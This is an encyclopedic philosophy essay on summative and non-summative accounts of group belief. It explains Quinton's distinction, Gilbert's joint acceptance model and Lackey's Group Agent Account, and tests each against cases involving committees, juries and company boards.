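# Summative and non-summative accounts of group belief

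## What it means to say that a group believes something

People ascribe group belief to a collective when they say that a committee, a company or a nation believes something. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. On a summative account, a group believes something only if enough of its members believe it, and the usual version requires most of them to. On a non-summative account, a group can believe something that few or none of its members believe. The dispute is part of social epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief in groups, and took its present shape in the 1970s and 1980s.

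People often say that groups believe things. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic summativism about group belief* collects ten examples from the internet, including that BP's board believes an agreement is in the long-term interest of the company and its shareholders, that almost half the Russian population believes it would struggle without government assistance, that the market is starting to believe Elon Musk will buy Twitter, and that a jury that believes a law is unjust can reject it. These statements have similar grammar, but a reporter would have to check them in quite different ways. The claim about Russians needs a survey. For the board, the reporter would look for a vote or a statement from someone with the authority to speak for it, and it is not obvious that the directors' private opinions matter. For the market, the reporter would look at the share price.

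The same group name can refer to different people in different belief reports. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew 2022) compares two sentences about Russia. The first says that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil, which most readers will take to be about the majority of Russians. The second says that in 1917, at the start of the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk, Russia believed Germany's demands would be milder than they turned out to be, which concerns only a handful of diplomats. Pettigrew also describes a jury whose members have all seen conclusive proof of guilt, which the judge then rules inadmissible. Without that proof they would think the defendant innocent, so they set it aside and acquit. Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that this jury believes the defendant is innocent, although every juror believes the opposite. The example is slightly weakened by the fact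 that a verdict of not guilty is not quite a declaration of innocence, but it shows how far a group's view can seem to differ from its members' views. Pettigrew concludes that talk of group belief is too ambiguous to be safe, a claim that can be assessed only after the rival accounts have been set out.

One view treats all talk of group belief as useful fiction. On this view, the Federal Reserve does not literally believe that interest rates should stay low, and people only speak as if it did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists reasons why this view has not appealed to philosophers in the field. Courts literally hold tobacco companies responsible, and responsibility seems to require that the company really intended something. Ascribing beliefs to organisations also helps people predict what they will do, which would be surprising if the ascriptions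 were all false. Neither reason is decisive (false theories sometimes predict well, as the same article concedes), and neither requires a group mind separate from the members, because a statement about the Federal Reserve could be true because of what certain people inside it think.

### Belief and acceptance

Anglophone philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most speakers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. The term does not imply hesitation or reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, though they hardly ever think about it. Belief is a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards what a sentence expresses (a proposition). One person may hope that it will rain, another may fear that it will, and a third may believe that it will.

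Belief differs from the other stances mostly in its function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the usual account, on which a belief represents the world as being a certain way. Evidence tends to produce and change beliefs. Beliefs serve as fixed points in a person's reasoning, and together with desires they lead to action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside.

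An old disagreement about belief becomes more pressing when the believer is a group. Many philosophers hold that a believer must have an internal representation with the right content, stored and available for use. Others think that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their position with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has any idea what is inside his head. Since a company has no head, someone who requires an inner representation will have to find it in the members, or in files and procedures, whereas someone who accepts the behavioural view can start from what the company does.

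Acceptance differs from belief. To accept a proposition is to adopt it as a premise for reasoning and action, which a person can do at will and for practical reasons. For example, a defence lawyer can accept during a trial that the client is innocent without believing it.

### Quinton's distinction

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton introduced the terms "summative" and "non-summative" in his 1975 address "Social Objects". He used them to classify statements about groups in general, including statements about what groups believe. "The French middle class is thrifty" is summative because it means that all or most of the people in that class, or at least the most influential of them, are thrifty. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" is non-summative because it describes how the aristocrats are ranked relative to one another, so it can't be true of any one aristocrat.

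Quinton treated every statement about a group's mental states like the statement that the middle class is thrifty. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* quotes him as saying that to ascribe a mental predicate to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". Quinton's example was the statement that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions, which he took to mean only that all or most industrial workers are determined to do so. He called this way of speaking metaphorical, as the fiction view might, but he held that the sentence has a plain paraphrase, which is true if the workers do have that determination.

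A social class such as the working class has no meetings and no spokesman, so its determination can only be the determination of workers. The disputed claim is that a group's attitudes are always those of its members in this way. Margaret Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) took the summative account to require that most members of a group believe the proposition, and argued that a non-summative account fits everyday talk better. In Gilbert's alternative, joint acceptance, the members openly take on a view together as the group's view, whatever each of them privately thinks.

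### Where the two sides divide

Stating the summative idea as "most members believe it" is natural but inaccurate, partly because it is unclear how large a majority is needed. In the Brexit referendum, 52 per cent voted to leave the European Union and 48 per cent to stay, and Broncano-Berrocal points out that people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to say that the British believed they should leave. The larger problem is that in many groups the members do not count equally.

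Train passengers, populations and mobs are unstructured groups, in which nobody has a special role in settling what the group thinks. Courts, boards and governments are structured, because they have offices, procedures and rules about who decides what. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela called the members with the authority to settle the group's view on a given matter its operative members. Everyone in an unstructured group is operative, while a structured group may have only a few operative members, or one. Some philosophers think this two-way division is too simple, and many real groups, such as a political party with a loose mass membership, don't fit neatly into either category. The division is still good enough to show what is wrong with determining a group's belief by counting how many members hold it.

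Broncano-Berrocal adapts a case about the United States Supreme Court from the philosopher Brian Epstein. Suppose that, under the Court's rules, when the Chief Justice assigns a justice to write on a question, that justice's opinion becomes the Court's. Justice Scalia, who has no such power, assigns a case to Justice Thomas, while Chief Justice Roberts assigns it to Justice Kagan. Both publish opinions, but only Kagan's is the opinion of the Court. Under these rules, it doesn't matter how many of the nine justices agree with her.

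Counting only operative members does not quite repair the formula either. A group might have ten members, all operative, and rules that give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. If the group's two experts believe a proposition and the other eight members believe it is false, the experts win by ten points to eight, and the group's position is rejected by four-fifths of its operative members. A summativist can accept this result, because the group's belief still consists in what some of its members believe, weighted by the group's own rules.

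In Broncano-Berrocal's wording, the principle that Gilbert named correlativism says that if a group believes that p, then at least one member of the group believes that p. Summative accounts accept this principle and non-summative accounts reject it. It is only a minimum requirement, since nobody supposes that Russia believes something just because one Russian does. Summativists still have to say how many members, or which ones, must believe it.

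A case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey illustrates the principle. A philosophy department must recommend a candidate for a job. No member thinks Jane is the most qualified, but they all agree to say that she is as the department's opinion, because the administration is most likely to approve her. Gilbert's account allows that the department believes Jane is the most qualified. Anyone who holds correlativism must deny this, and will probably add that the department has merely accepted the proposition. This is a divergence case, in which the group's apparent belief differs from the beliefs of its members. Much of the debate is about such cases, and a large part of that argument is over whether joint acceptance can ever amount to belief.

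Correlativism is easy to confuse with the broader thesis that everything about group belief comes down to individuals. Summativists can bring in voting rules and relations between members, as the case of the experts shows, and non-summativists usually say a great deal about what goes on in individual minds. Shokri's account in the journal *Dialogue*, for example, requires a sufficient majority of members to believe that, given certain considerations tied to the group, p, and to believe that the majority believes this too. It explains group belief entirely through members' beliefs. Yet Shokri fairly calls it non-summative, because the distinction depends on whether anyone has to believe p itself, and this account doesn't require that. A party member can believe that, given the party's principles, taxes ought to fall, and personally doubt that they ought to.

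### Common knowledge

Some philosophers have thought that a group does not necessarily believe something just because all its members do. Suppose every member of a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of what colleagues and students would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case, which follows Gilbert's work, to suggest that people would be unlikely to ascribe the belief to the department. The department seems to lack common knowledge of its members' shared belief. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

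Nobody consciously works through an endless series of such thoughts, and List notes that one could define common awareness as a disposition or treat it as basic and leave it undefined. But the higher levels matter in practice. List borrows a puzzle from computer science in which two divisions of an army, camped on separate hills, will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. Their only link is a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a plan but cannot know that it has arrived. The second sends a confirmation but cannot know whether that has arrived. Each further trip adds one level of belief about belief but leaves the next uncertain, so if each general insists on being sure that the other will attack, neither will attack, however many trips the messenger makes.

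### Three kinds of collective attitude

List argues that much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three things that people call a group's attitude. One of these, an aggregate attitude, is a summary of what the members think, produced by some rule. In this sense, the community of climate scientists believes in human-caused climate change. The summary depends on the rule, so a group may believe something under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds majority rule, and there is no further fact about what it believes in aggregate. The members do not need to do anything together or think of themselves as a group, so an observer can construct an aggregate attitude even for everyone born in a given year.

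Market prices can also indicate what a group believes, though less directly. In the Iowa market on American presidential elections, traders buy and sell bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the candidate a 0.6 probability of winning, and who is indifferent to risk, will pay up to 60 cents for the bet, because that is its expected value. The market price is therefore a measure of the traders' combined confidence, but only a rough one, because some of them will be betting on what other traders are going to think.

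Degrees of confidence are also a minor problem for the idea that a summary of a group's views must match the view of at least one member. If half a group gives rain a probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.8, the average is 0.6, which no member holds. Correlativism, as stated, concerns outright belief, so it does not cover this case. But it would be odd to conclude from an average that the group has a mind of its own, so a mismatch with every member is not by itself a sign that it does.

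A common attitude is one that every member holds, in common awareness that they all hold it. List's most familiar example is money, which keeps its value because people believe it has value and expect one another to believe so. Common attitudes have effects inside the group that an observer's summary of members' attitudes need not have. Mistakenly believing that an attitude is common can have similar effects. List cites a finding that in 1968 most white American adults grossly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. People who misjudge one another in this way may keep up a practice that few of them privately want.

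Corporate attitudes are those that a group holds as an agent in its own right. List defines an agent as a system with beliefs about its environment, goals for it, and the capacity to act on those goals in light of those beliefs. Companies, universities and states arguably qualify, but a stampede and the people who happen to be in Times Square at noon do not. A corporate belief is any state of the organisation that guides its actions as a belief would. Through its intelligence services, a state may act on beliefs about matters that most of its citizens have never considered. Presumably some analyst holds those beliefs, so the example alone does not refute correlativism. But the definition does not require any member to hold them, so non-summative accounts are most likely to succeed for corporate belief.

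If List is right, Quinton described aggregate attitudes correctly, and his only mistake was to treat them as the only kind of group attitude. Summativists who want one account for every group will reject this, and they can reply that a state may guide an organisation's conduct without being a belief. List's definition of an agent does not require consciousness, so it leaves open whether a group can believe something when neither the group nor any of its members is conscious. The definition also does not exclude machines, which raises the question of what each account implies about the beliefs of an AI system made up of several agents.

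## Summative accounts: a group believes what enough members believe

Correlativism holds that a group believes something only if at least one member believes it. Faria defends this view in *Group Belief* under the name minimal summativism. It contradicts non-summativism, but it gives no sufficient condition for group belief, so it cannot establish that a particular board or nation believes something.

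On the version of summativism that Faria calls liberal, a group believes p if and only if at least one of its members does. This fits the Catholic Church if the Pope can hold a belief on its behalf, but it gives the wrong result when a group is divided. If half the members of a Vatican Council believe that women can be priests and the other half believe that they can't, the liberal version implies that the Council believes both. Most summativists therefore set a stricter condition, but they disagree about how many members must believe p, which members must believe it, and whether anything besides their belief matters.

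### How many members, and which ones

According to simple summativism, a group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its members believe p. The word "significant" is deliberately vague. Older definitions required most or all members to believe p, which Broncano-Berrocal thinks is too strict for ordinary talk if "most" means more than a bare majority. People who disagree over whether the narrow Brexit vote showed what the British believed can agree on all the facts about the voters and still disagree about how many is enough. Broncano-Berrocal wants a definition that allows for this disagreement.

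But if half the members or fewer were enough, an evenly split group could believe p and also believe that p is false, the same problem as in the Vatican Council case. A threshold above one half rules this out, as long as no member believes both.

Simple summativism treats all members alike, which fails in the Supreme Court case, where only Justice Kagan's opinion counts. Operative-member summativism instead holds that a group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe p. The idea is older than Tuomela's term, since Quinton already allowed that a statement about a class might be true because of its most influential people.

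The Court is not an ideal example for a summativist. Under the imagined rules, the Court's opinion is whatever Kagan publishes, and she could publish an opinion she did not hold. The case shows only that authority matters, while the summativist needs to show that the belief of the person in authority matters.

Ball gives a cleaner example in *Critical Notice*. A company's chief executive believes p, while a junior employee believes that p is false. In a second version of the company, the staff and their beliefs are the same, but these two people have always had each other's jobs. The company may well believe p in the first case but not in the second. If so, what a group believes depends on its structure as well as on what its members believe.

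A summativist can accept this, because correlativism requires only that some member believe p. But it is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain group belief entirely through individuals, because an "operative member" is someone with a certain position in the group, so the explanation now refers to the group. Ball considers defining operative members instead by their causal influence on what the group does. That would also cover packs of dogs, which hunt together without having official positions. But influence comes in degrees, so this definition probably wouldn't sharply separate members who count from members who don't.

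Weighted summativism replaces the sharp line between operative and non-operative members with degrees of weight. A group believes p if and only if enough members believe p, where "enough" takes account of how much weight each member's opinion carries in settling the group's position on p. This version handles the group whose two experts outscore its eight other members. Simple summativism is the special case in which all members have the same weight, and the operative-member version is the special case in which non-operative members have a weight of zero.

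A weighted rule still needs a threshold. In the experts' group, p counts as the group's opinion whenever it scores more points than its denial. If one non-expert believed p and the other nine members had no view, p would win by one point to nil, but it would be strange to say that the group believed it. A sensible rule would also require some minimum share of the total weight, and people could argue about that share just as they argue about 52 per cent.

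### Whether members must know that they agree

According to common-knowledge summativism, a group believes p if and only if enough members, suitably weighted, believe p and it is also common knowledge in the group that they do. The case usually given for this version comes from Gilbert, who discussed it but eventually rejected it. In her example, an anthropologist writes that the Zuni tribe believes the north is the region of force and destruction. Asked for evidence, the anthropologist explains that every member believes this but is afraid to mention it, assuming that the others don't believe it and would mock the idea. Gilbert thought this explanation would cast doubt on the original statement. The same doubt arises about the philosophy department whose members all secretly think it immoral to eat meat.

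Broncano-Berrocal answers with a case that has the same structure. Every director of a company finds the chief executive obnoxious. Because promotion depends on getting along with him, they all behave as if he were pleasant, so each director concludes that the others like him. A major shareholder suspects the truth and sends them a questionnaire. Every director answers that they find the chief executive obnoxious but that the others find him nice. The shareholder then tells the other shareholders that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious and won't say so in public. This seems a perfectly good thing to say, although the directors have no common knowledge that they agree.

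Broncano-Berrocal does not claim that this refutes the common-knowledge clause. He concludes that one can get either reaction by choosing the details, so philosophers should weigh their reactions to cases against theoretical considerations, such as what people need the notion of group belief for.

The two cases may feel different for a less sweeping reason. Ball distinguishes "the jury believes that he is guilty", which is about a single thing, from "the jurors believe that he is guilty", which is about several people. The shareholder wanted to know what the directors thought and asked each of them separately, so "the board thinks" may be a loose way of saying "the directors think". The anthropologist is describing the outlook of a tribe, and there is little reason to count a view that nobody has ever voiced as part of that outlook. If this is right, the board case is weak evidence against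 the clause for groups taken as single things.

Large groups are a more serious difficulty. Perhaps most Russians in 1916 believed Rasputin was evil, but it is hard to see how every Russian could have known that most Russians believed it, let alone known that everyone else knew. If common knowledge is only a disposition to form such thoughts when the question comes up, this requirement is easier to meet, but a peasant in Siberia might still have had no idea what people thought in Petrograd. The common knowledge clause is plausible for a department or a tribe whose members talk to one another, but it would make most ordinary reports of whole populations' beliefs false.

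Gilbert thought that even common knowledge was not enough for group belief. She imagined a Food Committee and a Library Committee with exactly the same members, all of whom believe that the faculty drinks too much coffee. The Food Committee believes this too, but the Library Committee has no opinion, because coffee is not its business. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a dress-code committee and a telephone committee in which everyone's opinion of spandex trousers is common knowledge, and the result is the same. A summative account can't explain the difference between the committees, because their members and their members' beliefs are identical.

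Summativists have two incompatible replies. One is that the members' views on coffee carry no weight in settling the Library Committee's position, so weighted summativism gives Gilbert's verdict. This concedes that a committee can have opinions only within its remit. Lackey denies this, arguing that what a group can believe depends on what its members are able to believe and is not limited by its constitution. On her reply, the Library Committee does believe that people drink too much coffee, though saying so would be out of order. This fits less naturally with how people talk about committees, but the summativist doesn't have to explain why a rule about a committee's business should limit its beliefs.

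### Lackey's Group Agent Account

Lackey's Group Agent Account is probably the most influential summative account. She developed it in *The Epistemology of Groups*, largely out of a concern with blame. Ball describes two scandals that Lackey uses to introduce the problem. Volkswagen, which had deceived regulators about its cars' emissions, argued that certain individuals were responsible and the company was not. National Semiconductor, which the United States Department of Defense accused in 1984 of selling it badly tested computer chips, accepted responsibility as a company and would not blame anyone in particular. Lackey finds both positions inadequate. She wants to hold the group responsible in a way that depends on its members, so she ties the group's beliefs to theirs. Her main objection to joint acceptance, which she explains in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), is that it gives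 no way to distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies.

On the Group Agent Account, a group believes p if and only if two conditions hold:

1. A significant percentage of its operative members believe p.
2. The bases of their beliefs in p, added together, do not make a substantively incoherent set.

The bases of a belief are whatever the person holds it on, such as evidence, reasons or other beliefs. The percentage condition keeps the group's belief connected to the truth, because the members' beliefs are already connected to it. The coherence condition makes the account more than a count of believers. It concerns how the members' bases fit together, so no member could meet or fail it alone.

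Lackey calls her view neither strictly summative nor non-summative. Ball thinks it is plainly non-summative, because he takes summativism to be the claim that a group believes p just when its members separately do, and Lackey denies that the members' believing p is sufficient. The disagreement is mostly about labels. Lackey holds that members' belief is necessary, so she accepts correlativism and agrees with the summativists on the point that divides the two sides.

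### Whether the members' reasons must fit together

Lackey supports the coherence condition with a case about an English department. All its members accept that Sarah Peters is the best candidate. Half believe this because they think she is highly qualified. The other half think she is highly unqualified and want to sabotage the department, so they consider the best candidate to be the one most likely to lower its ranking. Lackey holds that the department does not believe that Peters is the best candidate.

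Most people would probably agree, but their reason may be that the saboteurs mean something different by "best". As Broncano-Berrocal notes, one could say that the two halves do not believe the same proposition, in which case the example is not about clashing grounds for a shared belief.

His own case avoids this problem. A teacher draws an equilateral triangle on the board and gives three students protractors but no rulers. They work out that if the angles are equal, the sides must be equal too. One student measures each angle as 60 degrees. Another, who is dyslexic, gets 61 degrees for each, and the third, with a faulty protractor, gets 62. Each tells the others only that the angles are all equal, and they conclude that the triangle is equilateral. Their measurements contradict one another, so on Lackey's account the group does not believe that the triangle is equilateral. Broncano-Berrocal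 finds this hard to accept. If the teacher then hands out rulers and the students confirm that the sides are equal, Lackey would have to say that the group has just acquired a new belief, when it seems to have found further support for one it already had.

Lackey could reply that a difference of one or two degrees is not *substantive* incoherence. *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation* (Nagel 2023) quotes a passage in which her target is bases that are "wildly conflicting", and the students at least agree that the angles are equal. The reply is fair, but she would still need to explain how much conflict is too much.

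In a case from Pettigrew, scientists have conflicting reasons for favoring one of two competing theories. Half the scientists in the field believe that theory one is simpler, that theory two explains more, and that simplicity always trumps explanatory power. The other half believe that theory two is simpler, that theory one explains more, and that explanatory power always trumps simplicity. Both halves conclude that theory one is right, and nobody is using a word in a private sense. On Lackey's account, the scientific community does not believe theory one. Pettigrew thinks it does, because the belief would explain much of what the community does. It funds projects that are of interest only if theory one is true, gives the theory more space in its textbooks, and hires people with the mathematics needed to understand it.

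One of Lackey's arguments for her condition is that a belief must be able to play a coherent part in the group's deliberation about what to do, and a belief with clashing bases can't. Pettigrew replies by imagining the community choosing a keynote speaker for its main conference. The scientists want a speaker who will challenge them without telling them falsehoods, so they invite a supporter of theory one, and all of them can follow that reasoning. The example works because the choice depends only on which theory is true. If the community had to decide how to improve theory one, half would want to protect its simplicity and half its explanatory power, and the shared belief would not help them much. Pettigrew shows that clashing bases do not always prevent joint deliberation.

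Lackey also argues that such a belief cannot be rationally evaluated. Suppose new evidence shows that theory one is simpler than anyone had thought but also explains less. This strengthens the theory's case for scientists who prize simplicity and weakens it for those who prize explanation. Lackey thinks there is no answer to whether the community's belief is now better or worse justified, and concludes that the community never had a single belief, only a collection of individual ones.

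Pettigrew thinks there could be an answer. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. A reliabilist could look at all the occasions on which the community's judgements about simplicity and explanation had divided in the same pattern, and check how often the resulting group belief was true. Comparing the results for the patterns before and after the new evidence would show whether the belief had become better or worse justified. In practice there might be very few such occasions. But Pettigrew does not defend reliabilism, and needs only one coherent way of evaluating the belief to answer the claim that there is none.

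Nagel has a further-reaching objection that does not depend on any theory of justification. Imagine an anti-vaccination group whose members all say that a company's vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half think the company faked its data and is selling overpriced salt water. The others think the disease is not serious, and may even grant that the vaccine works against it. The shared belief still predicts what the group will do and what else it will conclude, for instance that the government is wasting its money. It may even hold the group together, if members who deny it risk expulsion. Nagel suggests calling this an irrational belief. Individuals also hold beliefs on conflicting grounds, usually by keeping the grounds separate in their minds, and nobody concludes that they lack those beliefs.

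Lackey doesn't answer this in either of her two arguments. Ball's diagnosis is that clashing bases affect how readily a group will abandon its belief, not whether it has one. Ball also wonders whether a group might have basic beliefs, which rest on no bases.

Nagel raises a separate doubt about using responsibility as a guide to belief. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company know that smoking is harmful, and add people who think it harmless to the board until the original directors are a small minority. On Lackey's account, the company may now sincerely believe that smoking is harmless. Yet it seems no less responsible than before. If a group can remain responsible after its belief changes completely, judgements about blame are an uncertain test of what it believes.

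### When members hide what they believe

The percentage condition faces a separate objection, based on what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. This occurs when people privately believe one thing, each think the others believe the opposite, and all talk and act as if they agreed with that opposite view. The Zuni and the directors with the obnoxious chief executive are examples. *The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) applies the idea to a tobacco company. Its directors review the evidence, tell one another that smoking is dangerous, and decide to deny this in public. Secretly, each distrusts the science and thinks smoking is safe because people have smoked for years, but hides this for fear of being fired.

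All the operative members believe that smoking is safe, and on the same basis, so on Lackey's account the board believes it. But Lackey also requires that a group's beliefs be able to play a part in its deliberations, and this one can't, because no director will voice it. The opposite belief, that smoking is dangerous, explains why the directors tell senior managers that the public statement will be a lie, and why they take care to prevent leaks.

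Lackey could answer that the board is mistaken about its own belief, as people sometimes are. The paper responds that a group able to examine its beliefs critically must know what they are while it is examining them. This response draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge's work on individual minds, and the step from individuals to boards is open to question. A summativist has no reason to expect a board to have reliable access to its own beliefs when those beliefs are held by several members who are hiding them.

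Another case extends an argument by the philosopher Jessica Brown. Each member of a jury privately believes, because of racial bias, that the defendant is guilty, and is ashamed to say so. The admissible evidence strongly favours innocence, and the jurors assess it scrupulously and acquit. On Lackey's account, the jury believes the defendant guilty and has failed to respond to the evidence, though it seems to have responded very well. Summativists can reply that the jury accepted the defendant's innocence without believing it, and deserves praise for its reasoning. This reply is consistent, but they must still ascribe to the jury a belief that had no effect on anything the jury did.

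Changing the percentage condition brings other difficulties. If it counted the beliefs that members openly express, an oil company's board would wrongly count as believing that its chemicals are safe when the directors say so merely to win an argument. If it counted only sincere expressions, a group of mathematicians would not count as believing that two and two make four until they had said it aloud. If it counted what members accept, the account would no longer be summative. Adding a common knowledge condition helps with half of the problem. The tobacco board would not count as believing that smoking is safe, since the directors do not know that they agree, but it could not count as believing that smoking is dangerous either, because no director believes that.

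### Where summative accounts do well

Summative accounts work best for unorganised groups. The passengers on a train may believe that it is going to London. They have no procedures, have probably not discussed the matter, and have not committed themselves to anything together. Broncano-Berrocal uses this case against joint acceptance accounts, but simple summativism explains it easily, because enough of the passengers hold the belief. The same explanation works for the beliefs of populations and religious communities, and for the mathematicians' unspoken belief that two and two make four.

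Another advantage of these accounts is that the states they ascribe to groups are clearly beliefs. People can't simply decide to believe something. Nobody can choose to believe, to use Faria's example, that the United States is still a British colony. A belief is also mistaken if it doesn't match the world. If a group's belief consists in its members' beliefs, it has both features without further argument, whereas a non-summativist has to show that a state no member shares has them too.

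Summative accounts also explain uncertainty more easily. In a 2020 discussion hosted by the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, Lackey pointed out that a summative account can treat a group as unsure if its members are unsure, whereas on the joint acceptance account the members would apparently have to accept an uncertain state together. But if half of a Vatican Council is confident that a claim is true and the other half is confident that it is false, the council is divided, and a summativist needs some way to distinguish that from doubt.

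Faria adds that summativism is simple because it explains group belief through the ordinary beliefs of individuals, without a group mind. The account is simplest for the train passengers. For a court or a company, the summativist also needs offices, rules and weights to settle whose beliefs count.

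## Joint acceptance: a group believes what its members commit to uphold together

All summative accounts require at least one member of a group to hold a belief for the group to hold it. Gilbert uses divergence cases to argue that members' believing something is neither necessary nor sufficient for their group to believe it.

### Two committees with the same members

Gilbert argues that a group does not necessarily believe something just because all its members do. In her example, the Food Committee and the Library Committee have the same members, but only the Food Committee has a view on the faculty's coffee drinking. Lackey thinks the Library Committee shares that view, and she treats Gilbert's argument as one from irrelevance. Lackey's own example, which Shokri discusses, is an academic group whose members all believe that Whole Foods sells the best red pepper hummus in Chicago. On Lackey's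 reading, Gilbert denies that this is a group belief, on the grounds that hummus has nothing to do with the group's purposes.

Lackey rejects the assumption that a committee's remit limits its beliefs. Broncano-Berrocal explains that this assumption draws on how committees act. People set them up for particular jobs, and they have no power outside those jobs. But a committee may have opinions about things it has no power over. A Library Committee that can't remove the coffee machine, for example, might still disapprove of it.

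Shokri thinks Lackey has misread Gilbert, and that what's missing is common knowledge of what the other members believe. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the version with the dress-code and telephone committees, everyone's opinion of spandex trousers is common knowledge in both. The telephone committee differs in that its members have never, while meeting as that committee, proposed and agreed to a view of spandex. Its remit has little to do with this. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, describe a philosophy department whose weekly meeting has lasted for hours. One professor says that it has gone on long enough, the others murmur their assent, and the department now believes that it has. This doesn't depend on whether the department's constitution covers the subject. The Library Committee could presumably come to believe something about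 coffee in the same way.

Gilbert can therefore reach her conclusion without the premise that Lackey denies. But a summativist can still reply that the Library Committee believed the proposition all along and had no reason to mention it, as mathematicians may believe that two and two make four without having said so. The example of the committees will probably persuade only people who already doubt that groups can have unspoken beliefs.

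Shokri gives another version, in which the same panel of experts serves as both the Modern Art Jury and the Classical Art Jury of a small-town competition. An artist enters one work in both sections, and one jury finds it worthy of an award while the other rejects it. This example is weaker because each expert can consistently think that the work deserves a prize as modern art but not as classical art, so a summativist can accept both verdicts.

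### Views that no member holds

One case against correlativism is the philosophy department that puts Jane forward as the most qualified candidate, although no member thinks she is. The philosopher Reza Lahroodi contributed a similar case about a committee in a church known for its hostility to gay rights. The committee holds that gay marriage is morally impermissible and that openly gay people should have no vote in church affairs. Most of its members are privately open-minded, but they feel bound to follow the church's line. In Broncano-Berrocal's version, this is true of only most members, so the case counts against majority versions of summativism but not against correlativism. Faria discusses a stricter version, in which every member of a Catholic committee privately supports gay marriage.

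The church committee is a better case than the philosophy department because its view affects more of what it does. The department only has to send one name to the administration, whereas the committee defends the prohibition in public, devises arguments for it and publishes material condemning gay marriage. An observer who ascribed the belief to the committee would predict its behaviour well, and would be surprised if its next document approved of gay marriage.

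Faria takes another example from unpublished work by Gardiner. Two hundred people rank photographs of ten birds by beauty, and everyone puts the same bird, BlueBird, second. They disagree so widely about the rest that, after some discussion, the group nominates BlueBird as the most beautiful. Nobody is hiding anything or giving in to pressure. But the researcher asked the group for a nomination, and a group can nominate a compromise candidate that neither the group nor any of its members thinks is the best.

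Summativists generally say that in these cases the group has accepted a proposition without believing it. Faria compares the church committee to a president who thinks euthanasia immoral but approves a bill to legalise it because a large parliamentary majority has passed it. Lackey prefers to speak of a group's "official position". Shokri objects that this would make group belief too rare and would conflict with what people say about themselves. If ten friends each wanted to camp somewhere different, and settled on Banff because nobody could stand anyone else's first choice, they will say they believe Banff is the best option. Their saying so is not strong evidence of group belief, since "we believe" is often a polite way of saying "we have decided".

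Gilbert and Pilchman point out that the two sides agree about what happens in such groups but disagree about whether to call it belief or acceptance. The answer depends partly on whether a group can adopt the view at will, since individuals cannot adopt beliefs that way. But even someone who calls it acceptance needs to know how a group comes to have such a view, and Gilbert's account is the most detailed answer.

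### How a joint commitment forms

Gilbert restated the joint acceptance model from *Modelling collective belief* in her 1989 book *On Social Facts*. In the book's definition, as quoted by Faria, a group believes p if and only if its members jointly accept p. They jointly accept p if and only if it is common knowledge in the group that each member has intentionally and openly expressed willingness to accept p jointly with the others. Gilbert later put the account in terms of joint commitment. In her version with Pilchman, the members of a population collectively believe p if and only if they are jointly committed to believe p as a body.

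In Gilbert and Pilchman's simplest example, Joe meets Karen and, wanting to say something pleasant, remarks that it is a lovely day. Karen wants to be agreeable and says that it is. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman think Karen is right about what she and Joe believe together, whatever each privately thinks.

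If Jake decides to go to the store, he has a personal commitment. Other things being equal, he ought to go, in a sense of "ought" that isn't specifically moral, but he can end the commitment on his own by changing his mind. If Joe and Karen had each merely made a personal decision, either could drop their own without consulting the other. A joint commitment binds both of them and takes both their wills to create. Each must openly express readiness to commit the two of them together, on the understanding that nothing is binding until the other does the same. Karen's reply completes the process, and this is common knowledge between them.

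The requirements for such an expression are loose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members need not express themselves at the same time or even speak, since silence is often enough. Pressure does not cancel the commitment, so a person who goes along out of fear is still bound. Members may also have different motives, such as wanting the discussion to end or hoping to please someone powerful.

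The joint commitment is to believe p "as a body", so Joe and Karen must together imitate, in what they say and do, a single person who thinks it is a lovely day. Neither of them has to think so personally. Gilbert and Pilchman expect that a member who had no opinion beforehand will often come to share the group's view after having to express it on the group's behalf, but the group's belief doesn't depend on this.

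The formula needs some care when the Food Committee and the Library Committee have the same members. If "the members of a population" simply means certain people, then whatever the Food Committee is jointly committed to believe, the Library Committee is too. Kallestrup's *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* distinguishes a group from a mere collection of people. The twelve Swedish students in his department are one collection, not a group, whether they are picked out by nationality or by their parents' social status. But seven students who make up both a Library Committee and a Squash Club form two groups, because a group can change its members over time. If one student gave up squash, the club and the committee would no longer have the same members. Gilbert therefore needs the commitment to bind people as members of a particular group, and not when they meet as another.

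Several critics have suspected that the account is circular. In the 1989 definition, joint acceptance consists in people having expressed willingness to accept something jointly, and Tuomela objected that this leaves the central notion unexplained. The reply on Gilbert's behalf is that expressions of willingness explain how a joint commitment comes about, not what it consists in. Similarly, saying that a marriage begins when two people declare themselves willing to be married doesn't explain what marriage is.

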